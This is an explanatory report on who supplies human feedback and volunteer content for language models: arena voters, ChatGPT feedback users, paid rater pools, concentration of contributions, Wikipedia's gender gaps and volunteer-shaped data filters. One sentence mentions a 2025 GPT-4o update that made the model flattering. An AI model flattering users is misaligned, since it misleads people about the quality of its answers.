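The best-known arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project with roots at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company, LMArena, and now calls itself Arena. Anyone can take part with their own prompts, and the company shares some of the data with the models' developers.

LMArena says that not paying voters is a strength, because people who vote out of interest give better judgements. It also says its voters include experts whom data-labelling firms could not hire. Both claims may be true, but neither makes the voters representative. People who enjoy testing chatbots in their spare time are an unusual group, and the company's account includes no breakdown of voters by age, gender, education or country.

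The public record of votes has no such breakdown either, but it shows how the voters' judgements changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied votes from May 2023 to August 2024, keeping only the 1.26 million on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. If verdicts on such a pair changed, the cause had to be the voters, their prompts or the way the website presented and ran the models.

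Besides choosing a winner or declaring a tie, Arena's voters can say that both answers are bad. Chen and colleagues describe this choice with a simple rule. If a voter sees the quality of the two answers as *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ, and will accept nothing below a standard *r*, the voter rejects both when

max(*q*ₐ, *q*ᵦ) < *r*.

So if the models stay the same and rejections become more common, voters may have raised their standard or started to notice more faults.

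For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Allowing for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts reduced the trend only slightly, to 1.63 points a month. The share also kept rising between changes to the website's design.

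A change in who was voting could have produced the same pattern, for example if enthusiasts came first and sceptics later. To test this, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month. Rejections rose by 1.90 points a month within the same identifier, so individual voters apparently became harder to please. Newcomers were stricter too, with a person's first recorded vote 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers for each month later they arrived. Chen and colleagues think people judge each model against a standard formed by all their experience of AI, and that this standard rises as AI improves.

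Voters' choices between answers were much steadier. Among those who picked a winner in 2024, the share choosing the stronger model showed no trend. This is more reassuring for preference data made up of comparisons than for data made up of verdicts on single answers. A rater who accepted a reply in 2023 might have rejected it a year later, so a company that mixes ratings from different years may be mixing different standards even if its pool of raters has not changed.

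The study provides less information about who the voters were. The identifiers come from network addresses, so an office might count as one voter and someone who votes at home and at work as two. About 57% of the votes were on English prompts. The data cannot show whether the voters became older, less male or less technically minded over time, and Chen and colleagues caution that later voters may have differed from earlier ones in more than their experience of AI.

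The French government runs its own arena, compar:IA, to collect preferences from French speakers. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. Visitors need no account and only have to tick a box agreeing to the reuse of their data. They get no payment, ranking or badge.

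Taking part is easy partly because the site does not ask for age, education, occupation or region, but this means nobody can reweight the votes to match the French population. Termignon and colleagues say that participation skews towards people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that outreach through schools and other institutions reinforces this. Science, technology and education account for about 32% of the prompt categories. Confidential work is probably scarce because visitors know that the government may publish whatever they type. The team also removes any conversation in which it detects personal information (about 5% of conversations), along with the votes on it, which may well exclude some of the more personal requests for advice.

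The mix of visitors could soon change a great deal. Pix, a French platform that teaches and certifies digital skills, has built compar:IA into its AI course, and the team expects more than 1.5 million students to use the arena through the course in 2026. As with Wiki Education's coursework, this would reduce self-selection. It could also shift the pool of voters from AI enthusiasts to students, and without data on age, people using the votes would struggle to tell which group cast them.

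### Users who click a thumb

Products such as ChatGPT have by far the most potential raters, because any user can click a button under a reply to rate it. There is very little public evidence on who does. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, recruiting them through social media, online forums and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Men made up 63.1% of those who gave a gender. More than three-quarters of respondents were aged 18 to 34, and 41% had used AI or data-science tools more than casually before trying ChatGPT.

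In this group, 76% had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and 29% had written a comment. The researchers were looking for people who give feedback and screened the Prolific recruits accordingly, so these percentages do not estimate how common feedback is among users. Cooper and Zafiroglu say their sample does not represent ChatGPT users or those who submit feedback.

Comparisons within the sample are somewhat more informative. Daily users were more likely than others to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments, though both associations were weak. The types of feedback were generally similar across demographic groups, but the share who wrote comments varied by region. Habit and familiarity may therefore affect who responds more than gender does, but a survey like this is not enough to establish that.

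About a third of the 78 respondents who had not used any of the feedback features said it was because they did not know they could. Shaw and Hargittai found a similar obstacle on Wikipedia, where many readers did not know they could edit. Respondents who wrote comments mostly wanted to help develop AI or to improve how ChatGPT handled their own tasks. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives.

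Clicks also depend on how people feel about the answer. Suppose 1,000 people read the same reply, and 700 like it while 300 do not. If 2% of the satisfied readers and 10% of the dissatisfied ones click, the company receives 14 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down, so a reply that most people liked gets 32% approval. If the two rates were swapped, it would get 70 thumbs up and 6 thumbs down, or 92% approval. The result would be wrong even if the people who clicked matched the whole user base in age, gender and country. People who dislike the product enough to leave it also stop providing ratings.

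Timing also affects which judgments get recorded. A user who asks how to fix a leaking tap can tell immediately whether the reply is friendly and clear, but only later whether it works. Users who click straight away are rating their first impression, and Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that ChatGPT did not let users change their feedback afterwards. This would favour answers that please people immediately, which is one reason to be wary of thumbs-up data after the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flattering.

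In 2023, ChatGPT also asked for a rating when a user asked it for a second answer. Many of those users were presumably unhappy with the first one, so they were a poor sample of everyone who asked a question. By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes showed two answers and asked the user to choose. If the company chooses at random when to do this, the ratings will depend less on who feels strongly enough to look for a button, although people in a hurry may still ignore the request.

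A pool of raters that once matched a product's users can become skewed as the user base changes, even if the raters stay the same. Cooper and Zafiroglu cite surveys in which 14% to 16% of American adults had used ChatGPT in spring 2023, and 23% by March 2024. Suppose men made up 63% of users when 15% of adults had tried it, and men and women then joined in equal numbers. By the time 45% of adults had tried it, men would be about 54% of users. Findings about early adopters are therefore a poor guide to a product's users several years later, and any comparison between raters and users should give the date of both.

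| Pool | Entry and pay | Screening | Published about raters | Over-represented groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Upwork and Scale AI; paid | Tests, including agreement with researchers | Survey of 19 of about 40 | Graduates, under-35s |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Mechanical Turk, later Upwork; paid | Site qualification and amount of work | Gender, race, age, education | Americans, graduates |
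| Later company pools, to September 2025 | Outside firms, where disclosed; paid | Rarely described | No demographic breakdown | Unknown |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | Open website; unpaid, with points | Moderation after entry | Survey of 270 of over 13,500 | Men, people in their twenties |
| Arena | Open website; unpaid | Open to anyone | Votes, without demographics | Probably people who enjoy testing AI |
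| compar:IA | Open website and schools; unpaid | Open to anyone | Prompts and votes, without demographics | People interested in AI, probably students |
| ChatGPT feedback | Any user; unpaid | Not disclosed | Outside survey of 526, from 2023 | Probably frequent users |

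## Measuring how unevenly contributions are spread

Surveys of editors and raters count each respondent once, however much they contribute, so measuring concentration takes a separate count of each person's contributions.

### The 1% rule

The best-known description of how online communities divide their work is the *1% rule*, or 90-9-1 rule. In the version that web-usability expert Jakob Nielsen gave in *Participation Inequality* (2006), 90% of users in most communities never contribute, 9% contribute a little, and 1% account for almost all the activity. This is a rule of thumb, and the real proportions vary.

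van Mierlo (2014), in *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks*, tested it on forums for people dealing with problem drinking, depression, panic disorder or smoking. Their 63,990 registered members wrote 578,349 posts between 2001 and 2012. The most active 1% wrote 73.6% of the posts, the next 9% wrote 24.7%, and everyone else wrote 1.7%. Van Mierlo concluded that the rule held. It did at the top, but 19.4% of members had posted at least once, about twice as many as the rule predicts. Some 6,000 of the people in the study's "lurker" group had written something.

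The percentages also depend on who is counted in the total. The busiest 1% of members were 641 people, or about 5% of those who had ever posted. They were less than 1% of the audience, because anyone could read the forums without registering.

Definitions and dates may affect the measured concentration just as much. In van Mierlo's data, the top 1% of members wrote 75% of the posts on the quit-smoking forum StopSmokingCenter. *Superusers in Social Networks for Smoking Cessation*, another study of the same forum, attributes 46% of the content to 1.1% of registrants.

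Other platforms are similarly uneven. A chart in *Power Users and Lurkers*, a chapter of an online textbook, shows that the top 10% of American Twitter (now X) users posted 80% of the tweets. The chapter also cites a 2013 study of the programming site Stack Overflow, in which 65% of users had answered only one question and 8% had answered more than five. Alibaba used votes from Stack Exchange, which includes Stack Overflow, as preference data. The study's figures cover answers, not votes, which could be more or less concentrated.

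### Why estimates for Wikipedia differ

Wikipedia keeps a public record of its edits, yet estimates of the busiest editors' share of the work vary widely. Even the figures attributed to Jimmy Wales differ. *Who Writes Wikipedia?* (Chhabra and Iyengar, 2020) cites a 2005 lecture in which he said that 2.5% of users made half of all edits. *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007) quotes him as saying that 2% did 75% of the work.

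Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. The simplest measure is the number of edits, which WereSpielChequers and Rutherford (2011) used in their Signpost article *Report on Editcountitis*. In an edit count, adding a comma counts as much as creating a page. Kittur and colleagues, as summarised by Priedhorsky and colleagues, also counted the words editors added and deleted.

Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated how often readers saw each editor's words. If someone adds 50 words and readers open the page 1,000 times before anyone removes them, that editor gets credit for 50,000 word views. The method ignores very common words and assumes that people read the whole page. Purdue University's *Wikipedia's 1%* (2017), a news article about research by Sorin Matei and Brian Britt, gives a share of all content instead.

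| Source and period | Most active group | Measure | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kittur and colleagues, mid-2006 | Users with at least 10,000 edits | Edits | 20% |
| Kittur and colleagues, to mid-2006 | Users with at least 10,000 edits | Words added or deleted | about 30% |
| Priedhorsky and colleagues, 2002–2006 | Top 0.1% by edits, about 4,200 editors | Word views | 44% |
| Priedhorsky and colleagues, 2002–2006 | Top 10% by edits | Word views | 86% |
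| Purdue University, 2001–2010 | Top 1% | Content | about 80% |
| WereSpielChequers and Rutherford, to March 2011 | 4,000 busiest editors | Edits | 27% |

By these measures, the busiest editors account for a larger share of what people read than of edits made. Automated accounts, or bots, also complicate edit counts. In Priedhorsky and colleagues' data, nine of the ten accounts with the most edits were bots, but none of the ten with the most word views were. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026) report in *Wikipedia at 25* that bots approved by Wikipedia made nearly 40% of edits in 2024.

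Chhabra and Iyengar reached a very different result by ranking editors separately within each of the 100 most-edited articles. They credited each word to the person who first added it. The least active 90% of an article's editors typically made no more than four edits each, but together they added at least as much new text as the most active 1%, and at least as much of the text that survived. In the article on George W. Bush, the person who added the most surviving words edited the article once. About 61% of edits to that article by the most active 1% only deleted, rearranged or formatted material, compared with 38% of edits by the least active half.

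This is consistent with the other studies, because someone who edited the Bush article once may have made 50,000 edits elsewhere, so a small group could still have written most of Wikipedia. The most-edited articles are also unusual, with at least 3,000 editors each. But the study does show that people who count edits can mistake maintenance for authorship. Counting works better for ratings, because one comparison usually has about as much influence on training as another.

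The size of the "top 1%" of Wikipedia editors can vary by a factor of more than 50, depending on who counts as an editor. Seets and colleagues report that more than 15 million registered users have edited the English Wikipedia, so the top 1% would be more than 150,000. About 270,000 had edited it in the previous 30 days, and 1% of those is about 2,700.

Measured inequality also depends on the period counted. Yun, Lee and Jeong (2016), in *Early onset of structural inequality in the formation of collaborative knowledge, Wikipedia*, analysed the full histories of 863 Wikimedia projects up to March 2016. As projects grew, all-time edit totals became more unequal, while the distribution within each successive block of 10,000 edits became more equal. All-time totals include busy editors who have since left. Matei also describes a leading group whose members change. But those who stay tend to remain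 busy. Around a project's millionth edit, 58.1% of returning editors who had been in the top tenth for one block were in the top tenth for the next. A developer that trains on every rating it has collected is using something like the all-time totals, so raters who left long ago may still have a large influence.

### Power users in preference data

Shares for preference data are harder to find. OpenAssistant's volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each, though a few "power users" did far more. Kilcher and colleagues advise taking this imbalance into account when looking for bias, and warn that some users may have automated their contributions.

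In paid projects, contributions can become concentrated through deliberate choices. Anthropic, for example, kept its most prolific crowdworkers. This is a sensible way to get a lot of work done, but it gives the people who stay a larger share of the ratings.

Voting seems less concentrated on 3D Arena, a website where visitors compare computer-generated 3D objects. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 users between June 2024 and the end of May 2025. The median user cast 8 votes and the mean was 15.2. Only 3.7% of users cast more than 50. Ebert takes this as evidence of broad engagement rather than dominance by a few "super voters".

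The 3.7% amounts to about 300 people, who supplied somewhere between about 12% and 66% of all votes. The share is at the low end if each of them cast just 51 votes, and at the high end if everyone else voted as little as the published figures allow. Publishing the share of votes from the busiest 1% or 5% of users would show how concentrated the voting was without identifying anyone.

### From a hundred raters to fifteen

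The *Gini coefficient* measures unevenness on a scale from 0, when everyone contributes equally, to 1, when one person contributes everything. Chhabra and Iyengar found an average of 0.61 for edits within the 100 articles they studied.

A Gini coefficient does not depend on the size of the pool. The *effective number of raters* does, and for preference data it is often more useful. It is the number of equally active raters who would give as much independent information as the actual pool. If *n* is the number of labels from each rater, and Σ means adding up over all the raters, then

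effective number = (Σ*n*)² / Σ*n*².

Suppose 100 raters give 10,000 labels, and ten of them give 800 each:

1. The ten busy raters give 8,000 labels. The other 90 share the remaining 2,000, or about 22.2 each.
2. The square of the total is 10,000² = 100,000,000.
3. The sum of the squares is 10 × 800² + 90 × 22.2², or about 6,444,000.
4. Dividing the first by the second gives about 15.5.

The pool has 100 people, but the developer learns about as much from it about people's general tastes as from 15 or 16 people who did equal amounts of work. Its Gini coefficient is 0.70. A pool a hundred times larger with the same pattern would have the same Gini coefficient, but its effective number would be about 1,550. The effective number cannot exceed the headcount, so the roughly 40 contractors on InstructGPT could not have counted as more than 40, however evenly they shared the work.

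The formula comes from the way personal tastes average out. Suppose people differ in how often they prefer the longer of two answers, and call the standard deviation of those differences *s*. Each judgement also has some random variation, with standard deviation *e*. If *R* is the effective number of raters and *N* is the number of labels, the variance of the pool's average is

*s*²/*R* + *e*²/*N*.

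More labels from the same people shrink only the second term. If *s* is 20 percentage points and *e* is 50, the average of 10,000 labels would typically miss the true average by about 5 points in the uneven pool, and by about 2 points if all 100 raters had done equal work. If the raters had no lasting differences in taste, *s* would be zero and the error would be half a point in both cases. So concentration matters most when raters consistently disagree with one another.

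This calculation assumes that the busy raters are a random sample of the population of interest. If their tastes differ from everyone else's, the average will be biased no matter how many raters there are.

As in the earlier example of gender, a pool with equal numbers of raters from two groups can still get most of its labels from one of them. Suppose 50 of the 100 raters are under 40, and eight of the ten busiest are in that group. The younger group then gives 8 × 800 + 42 × 22.2 labels, or about 7,330, which is 73% of the data. Even if age had no connection with how much people rated, at least eight of the ten busiest would come from the same age group about 9% of the time.

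### Are heavy contributors better informed?

Concentration would be less worrying if the busiest people were also the best judges, and there is some evidence for this on Wikipedia. Chhabra and Iyengar used an automated classifier to assess each edit to the George W. Bush article. It attributed 82% of the damaging edits to the least active 90% of editors and only 1% to the top 1%, although each group made about a third of the good-faith edits. But the classifier was trained on edits that other editors had reverted, so it partly measures how well people know Wikipedia's customs. Someone can know the subject without knowing those customs, as the one-time editor with the most surviving words suggests.

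Heavy contributors may also care unusually strongly about what they do. Matei says a sense of mission drives Wikipedia's leading editors, much as in political or religious movements. Demographic data may not reveal such differences. In *Demographic and Indication-Specific Characteristics Have Limited Association With Social Network Engagement*, van Mierlo, Li and colleagues (2017) studied 24,954 members of four health support groups and found that demographic traits and details of members' conditions had only a limited association with how much they took part. A developer could therefore match its busiest raters to the population on age and gender and still have raters with unusual tastes.

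Whether practice improves ratings probably depends on what is being rated. Practice may help someone spot a wrong dosage in a medical answer, but it can't make a preference for brisk replies more correct. A developer could test this by giving busy and occasional raters the same answers, including some with known errors. If the busy raters catch more of the errors, there is a case for giving them more of that kind of work. If the two groups differ only on tone, the busy raters' extra labels give their tastes more weight without making the data more accurate.

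Screening for fraud raises a similar problem. 3D Arena flags users whose votes depart so far from the consensus that the probability of it happening by chance is below 1 in 100,000. If voters normally agree with the consensus 70% of the time, someone who cast eight votes and disagreed every time would not be flagged, because the probability of that is about 1 in 15,000. A user with hundreds of votes could be flagged for a much milder departure. The test is best at catching heavy voters, who could do the most damage, but it might also remove a sincere one with unusual taste, although in practice it flagged only 31 accounts.

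### Capping labels per person

The simplest way to reduce concentration is to limit how many labels from each person go into the training data. The table shows the results of applying different caps to the invented pool of 100 raters, in which eight of the ten busiest are under 40.

| Cap per person | Labels left | Effective number of raters | Labels from under-40s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 15.5 | 73% |
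| 400 | 6,000 | 21.9 | 69% |
| 200 | 4,000 | 36.0 | 63% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 62.3 | 58% |

A cap of 100 quadruples the effective number of raters but discards 70% of the labels. If raters' tastes differ as much as in the earlier calculation, the cap improves the estimate of the average taste, reducing the typical error from about 5 points to under 3. If their tastes differ by only 2 points, as they might on a question of fact, the error rises from 0.7 to 0.9 because the lost labels matter more than the extra balance. Discarding labels could also leave a reward model with too few examples of some kinds of prompts.

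Setting the cap before collection begins avoids the waste. With a limit of 100, the developer could recruit 70 more people to give 100 labels each, which would restore the total to 10,000 and raise the effective number to about 118. But it would have to find, screen and train them, and stop the busiest raters from using second accounts to get round the limit. For specialist work, there may be nobody else to recruit. If only three of a company's raters can judge answers about heart surgery, capping their labels would mean checking fewer of those answers or giving the job to people who know less about the subject.

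## Testing whether missing contributors change the content

Most of Wikipedia's editors are men, so people often expect its articles to favour men too. *Visibility layers*, a paper on Wikipedia's gender gaps, sets out the usual reasoning: editors write proportionally more about people of their own gender, so a contributor gap leads to a content gap. This fits the English Wikipedia, where 20.3% of biographies (432,400 of 2,125,458) were about women on 18 April 2026, according to the volunteer group WikiProject Women in Red. But equal numbers of men and women might also have written far more about men, because published sources about women are scarce.

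The case of physicist Donna Strickland shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. When she won a Nobel Prize in 2018, her two male co-winners had Wikipedia articles and she did not. Many people blamed sexist editors. Bayer (2021), in *Gender bias and statistical fallacies, disinformation and mutual intelligibility*, points out that an editor had deleted a 2014 article about her within minutes for copyright infringement, not because she seemed unimportant. A reviewer rejected a later draft because its references did not show that she qualified. The reviewer may have been too strict, the draft's author may have missed good sources, or journalists may have written too little about her.

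If the sources explain the gap, men and women with equally good coverage in other sources should be equally likely to have Wikipedia articles. If editors' choices explain it, male and female editors should choose different subjects, and the content should change when different people edit or when existing editors change their habits.

It is also unclear what share of biographies should be about women. Koren's 2025 opinion piece, *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, starts from volunteers' lists of the most important topics. Women are 8.2% of the 110 people on a list of 1,000 topics, 10.2% of the 1,955 people on a list of 10,000, and 16.8% of the 14,645 people on a list of 50,000. A list of everyone who has ever lived would be about half women. Interpolating between these figures, Koren estimates that women should have about 25% of the biographies in an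 encyclopedia of Wikipedia's size.

Koren calls the extrapolation "rather pseudo-scientific", and Wikipedia volunteers compiled the lists, so the lists may share any bias in the articles. Still, the size of the gap depends heavily on the benchmark. If nobody added any more biographies of men, volunteers would need to write about 132,000 biographies of women to bring women's share to 25%, and about 1.26 million to bring it to 50%.

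### What men and women choose to edit

The most direct evidence that editors' gender matters comes from Hinnosaar, who examined the records of 65,398 men and 9,419 women who had edited biographies on the English Wikipedia and stated their gender. On average, 31% of the biographies the women edited were about women, compared with 17% for the men. Women who fear harassment may keep their gender private, so these editors may not be typical.

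Hinnosaar's survey on Mechanical Turk avoided that problem. It asked people to choose a biography on Wikipedia and find something to add to it. This is most of the work of an edit, though they did not have to make the edit itself. Among those who had not been told about Wikipedia's gender gap, 31% of the women and 11% of the men chose a woman's biography. The difference remained after controlling for age, education, work and editing experience.

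These figures allow a rough estimate of what equal numbers of male and female editors would change. If 14% of editors are women, and men and women choose biographies as the registered editors of their gender did, about 19% of the biographies edited would be about women. With equal numbers of men and women, the figure would be 24%. These estimates assume that all editors are equally active and that new women editors would have the same interests as the current ones. On the same assumptions, most of the biographies edited would be about men even if every editor were a woman.

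Telling people about the gap had a larger effect, raising the proportion who chose a woman from 11% to 24% among men and from 31% to 54% among women.

A lack of reader interest does not seem to explain the shortage of women's biographies. In September 2014, 23% of men's biographies averaged less than one view a day, compared with 13% of women's. *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (2016) also reports that the women on Wikipedia are more notable than the men, and interprets this as a sign that women face a higher bar. Uneven press coverage could also explain this difference. If newspapers covered thousands of minor male politicians and very few minor female ones, the men on Wikipedia would be less notable on average even if editors applied the same standard to everyone.

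### Comparing people with similar achievements

An outside list of notable people can help show whether a gap in coverage comes from editors' choices or from history. Wagner, Garcia and colleagues (2015), in *It's a Man's Wikipedia?*, checked three such lists against six language editions. Wikipedia covered a slightly higher proportion of the women than of the men, though the difference was not statistically significant.

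The lists were not very independent of Wikipedia, however. One included only people who already had articles in more than 25 languages, and another drew partly on Wikipedia's data. The third came from a book about eminent people in the arts and sciences, and only 88 women on it had articles, compared with 3,914 men. If a list includes some less famous men but only very famous women, good coverage of the women proves little. Reagle and Rhue (2011) compared Wikipedia with *Encyclopædia Britannica* and found that Wikipedia was more likely to be missing the women in *Britannica* than the men.

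*The representation of female economists on Wikipedia* (Venus, 2024) provides a better test because it selects people by their careers, following more than 32,000 economists who published in leading journals between 2001 and 2019. Women were 53% less likely than men to have an article. After allowing for publications, citations, prizes, editorial posts and length of career, they were 9% less likely, so most of the gap reflected differences in careers. Discrimination in economics may have caused some of those differences, but recruiting more women to edit Wikipedia would not remove them.

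The remaining gap also changed over time. In the 2000s, editors were less likely to start an article about a woman than about a man with a similar record. From 2011 onwards, editors with no link to a gender-equality campaign treated the two about equally. By 2019, editors who belonged to such campaigns had written about 40% of the roughly 250 articles on women economists. Editors seem to have become more even-handed even though women's share of contributors was about the same in the 2011 and 2018 surveys.

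Results for other subjects make it even harder to blame editors' gender alone. Controlling for fewer measures of achievement, Venus found that women psychologists were 31% less likely than comparable men to have an article, while women mathematicians were 72% more likely. Wikipedia covers both fields, and a large majority of its editors are men. The people who write about mathematicians may differ from those who write about psychologists, but a survey of all Wikipedia editors would not show that.

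### Deletion and wording

Editors could also create a gap by removing articles. Any registered user can nominate an article for deletion, and volunteers usually discuss the nomination for about a week. The sociologist Francesca Tripodi found that between January 2017 and February 2020, women were the subjects of 17–18% of biographies but more than 25% of those nominated for deletion each month. Editors were also more likely to keep the nominated biographies of women than those of men, which she took as evidence that nominators were underestimating women. *Ms. Categorized*, a summary from Tripodi's research centre, CITAP, describes editors flagging women's biographies as not notable enough during the events organised to write them.

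Bayer objects that Tripodi did not allow for other differences between biographies of women and men. For example, newer articles attract more nominations for deletion, and many of the biographies of women are new. Researchers also disagree about what would count as bias. Tripodi took the higher survival rate of women's biographies as evidence of bias, while others had looked for a lower rate.

*Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024) followed 1.98 million biographies from their creation until November 2023 to account for article age. Among articles of the same age, editors nominated biographies of women for deletion at a rate about 26% higher than biographies of men. This estimate adjusts for whether the subject was alive and when the article was created, but not for writing quality or the subject's notability. Of the biographies they then discussed, editors deleted 45.9% of those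 about women and 52.4% of those about men.

These opposing effects leave a small difference overall. Deletion debates removed about 2.4% of all the women's biographies in the data and 2.0% of the men's. If the rates had been equal, about 1,700 more women would have kept their articles, which would hardly change women's share of nearly 2 million biographies. The data leave out faster forms of deletion and cannot be used to measure how many people stopped writing after someone challenged their work. But Venus also found that the gap among economists came mainly from articles nobody had written.

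Differences in wording may matter more to a language model, which learns from the text of each article. Wagner and colleagues found that women's biographies emphasize family and romantic relationships much more than men's do. *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* reports that editors tended to use abstract words for men's good qualities and women's bad ones. Calling someone "generous" is more abstract than saying they gave money to a hospital, and suggests a lasting trait.

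It is unclear how much of this comes from the editors. An article may dwell on a scientist's marriage because the newspaper profiles it cites do. Comparing each article with its sources would help settle the question, but these studies mostly compared articles about women with articles about men.

Researchers comparing links between articles could easily mistake another cause for bias. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Bridging Wikipedia’s Gender Gap, One Article at a Time* describes research in which articles about women were harder to reach by following links. Venus found that articles about women economists had about 29 fewer incoming links on average than those about men, but the gap disappeared after accounting for article age, since newer articles have had less time to collect links.

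### How a campaign changed the balance

The Women in Red campaign began in July 2015, when about 15% of the English Wikipedia's biographies were about women. The share reached 20% in December 2024. Comparing the April 2026 count with Hinnosaar's figures for September 2014 suggests that women account for about 24% of the biographies added in between, although the two counts may use slightly different definitions. The overall share rises slowly because it includes all the older biographies. It might also have risen without the campaign, and there is no comparable Wikipedia without efforts to close the gap to test this against.

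The effect is clearer in a smaller field. Bayer and Czarking0 review a 2026 study by Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar of 2,104 women and 3,721 men on the biology faculties of leading American research universities. Women were significantly less likely than men to have a Wikipedia biography until 2018, but the trend reversed in 2022. By 2024, 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men had one, according to WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers* (2026).

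Members of Women in Red created 78 of the 163 women's biographies started since 2015. Without those 78, only about 5.7% of the women would have had a biography, still a smaller share than among the men. Some of the articles would probably have appeared anyway, so this comparison may exaggerate the campaign's effect. Women with biographies also had fewer publications and shorter careers than men with biographies, which suggests that men in this field may now need stronger records than women to get one. A 2026 survey of 1,839 professors in Germany found a similar advantage for women in science and engineering, but no difference in other fields.

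Men were still about 80% of Wikipedia's editors in 2024, so a large contributor gap does not guarantee a content gap in the same direction. Who contributes still matters. A fairly small group of people who wanted to write about women changed the result, and a survey of gender alone would have missed that interest. It also helped that one editor can write a great deal. The physicist Jess Wade had written more than 2,100 biographies by February 2024, many of them about women in science.

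Volunteer mapping also shows the risk of guessing people's interests from their gender. In *The Gendered Geography of Contributions to OpenStreetMap*, Das, Hecht and Gergle (2019) found that far more men than women contributed to OpenStreetMap, a free world map made by volunteers. Men and women also mapped different things in different places. Contrary to the usual argument, men made a higher proportion of their contributions in places associated with women, and women in places associated with men. Recruiting women might therefore have improved coverage of places associated with women less than an organiser expected.

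### From volunteers' choices to training data

Language models are trained directly on Wikipedia. Venus cites an estimate that Wikipedia supplies 3–5% of the training data for many of them. Volunteers have also influenced which other web pages developers use.

OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, is the clearest example. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe how they built its training set, WebText. They wanted pages that people had found worthwhile, but paying someone to read the whole web would have cost too much, so they collected pages linked in posts on the discussion site Reddit that had a score of at least three (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). After cleaning, they had about 8 million documents. They left out Wikipedia because many of their tests used it.

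A score of three is a low threshold, so what users chose to post probably mattered more than the votes. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. WebText did not necessarily favour young men's interests to the same degree. Testing whether it did would require a similar collection chosen by a more balanced group. The Wikipedia research shows how unreliable it can be to guess a collection's content from its contributors' demographics.

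With its successor, GPT-3, OpenAI extended these choices to pages that no Reddit user had posted. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained a *quality filter*, a program that scores pages by how closely they resemble a set of good examples. The examples came from WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books. The filter gave each page a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a random draw then decided whether to keep it. The chance of keeping a page works out as

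(2 − *s*)⁻⁹.

A page with a score of 0.9 had a 42% chance of being included, one with 0.8 had a 19% chance, and one with 0.5 had less than a 3% chance. A small difference in style could therefore greatly change how much of a group's writing reached the model. OpenAI also used its preferred sources more heavily in training. An enlarged version of WebText made up about 4% of the available text but 22% of the text used in training.

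Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers to test whose writing it would let through. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not track other signs of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sites or whether a book had won a major prize, which suggests that better writing does not explain the difference.

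This is good evidence that the filter favoured some groups' writing over others'. It doesn't show that Reddit's users were responsible, because the filter's examples of good text also included Wikipedia and books. Training a separate filter on each source and comparing the results would show how much each contributed.

Volunteers' judgements also went into models that score answers. In the 2021 Anthropic study of votes and reverts, Askell and colleagues scored Stack Exchange answers by taking log₂(1 + votes), rounding it to a whole number, and adding one point if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. Without that point, an answer with 7 votes scored 3 and one with 15 votes scored 4, so for an answer with 7 votes, the asker's acceptance counted as much as eight more votes. The logarithm kept very popular answers from getting very high scores, but it could not account for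 people who never voted.

The reverts carry a different risk. If editors are more likely to undo the work of women who are new to editing, as Lam and colleagues found, a model could learn from those decisions. Using only reverts of suspected vandalism should make this less likely, but it still relies on editors to recognise vandalism.

Some later developers used volunteers' choices in new ways. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a filter trained to recognise pages that Wikipedia editors would cite. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a filter for an open dataset partly on popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) instead asked a language model to rate pages for educational value. This removed volunteers from the rating step, although the model had learned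 from text that people chose to write.

Forum votes were still used in preference training in 2025, when Alibaba used votes from Stack Exchange. The leading companies publish too little about their filters for outsiders to tell how much volunteers' choices affect the newest models.

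## Testing whether raters' backgrounds change their ratings

A pool of raters that is 90% male produces skewed data only if men and women rate differently. Researchers test this by comparing groups, but the claim that background affects ratings can mean three different things:

- Individuals: knowing a person's background helps to predict that person's ratings.
- Averages: groups differ in how often they choose an answer, or in the scores they give.
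- Outcomes: a different mix of raters would change a majority verdict or the ranking of models.

Suppose 60% of men and 56% of women prefer a brisk answer to a sympathetic one. The averages differ, but knowing someone's gender barely helps predict their choice, and most raters prefer the brisk answer whatever the mix of men and women. If the figures were 52% and 48%, gender would help just as little, but the majority preference would depend on whether the pool had more men or more women.

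### Who prefers which models

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 English-speaking people from 75 countries held with 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers asked each person to hold two conversations about their values, two about something controversial and two about anything they liked. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider.

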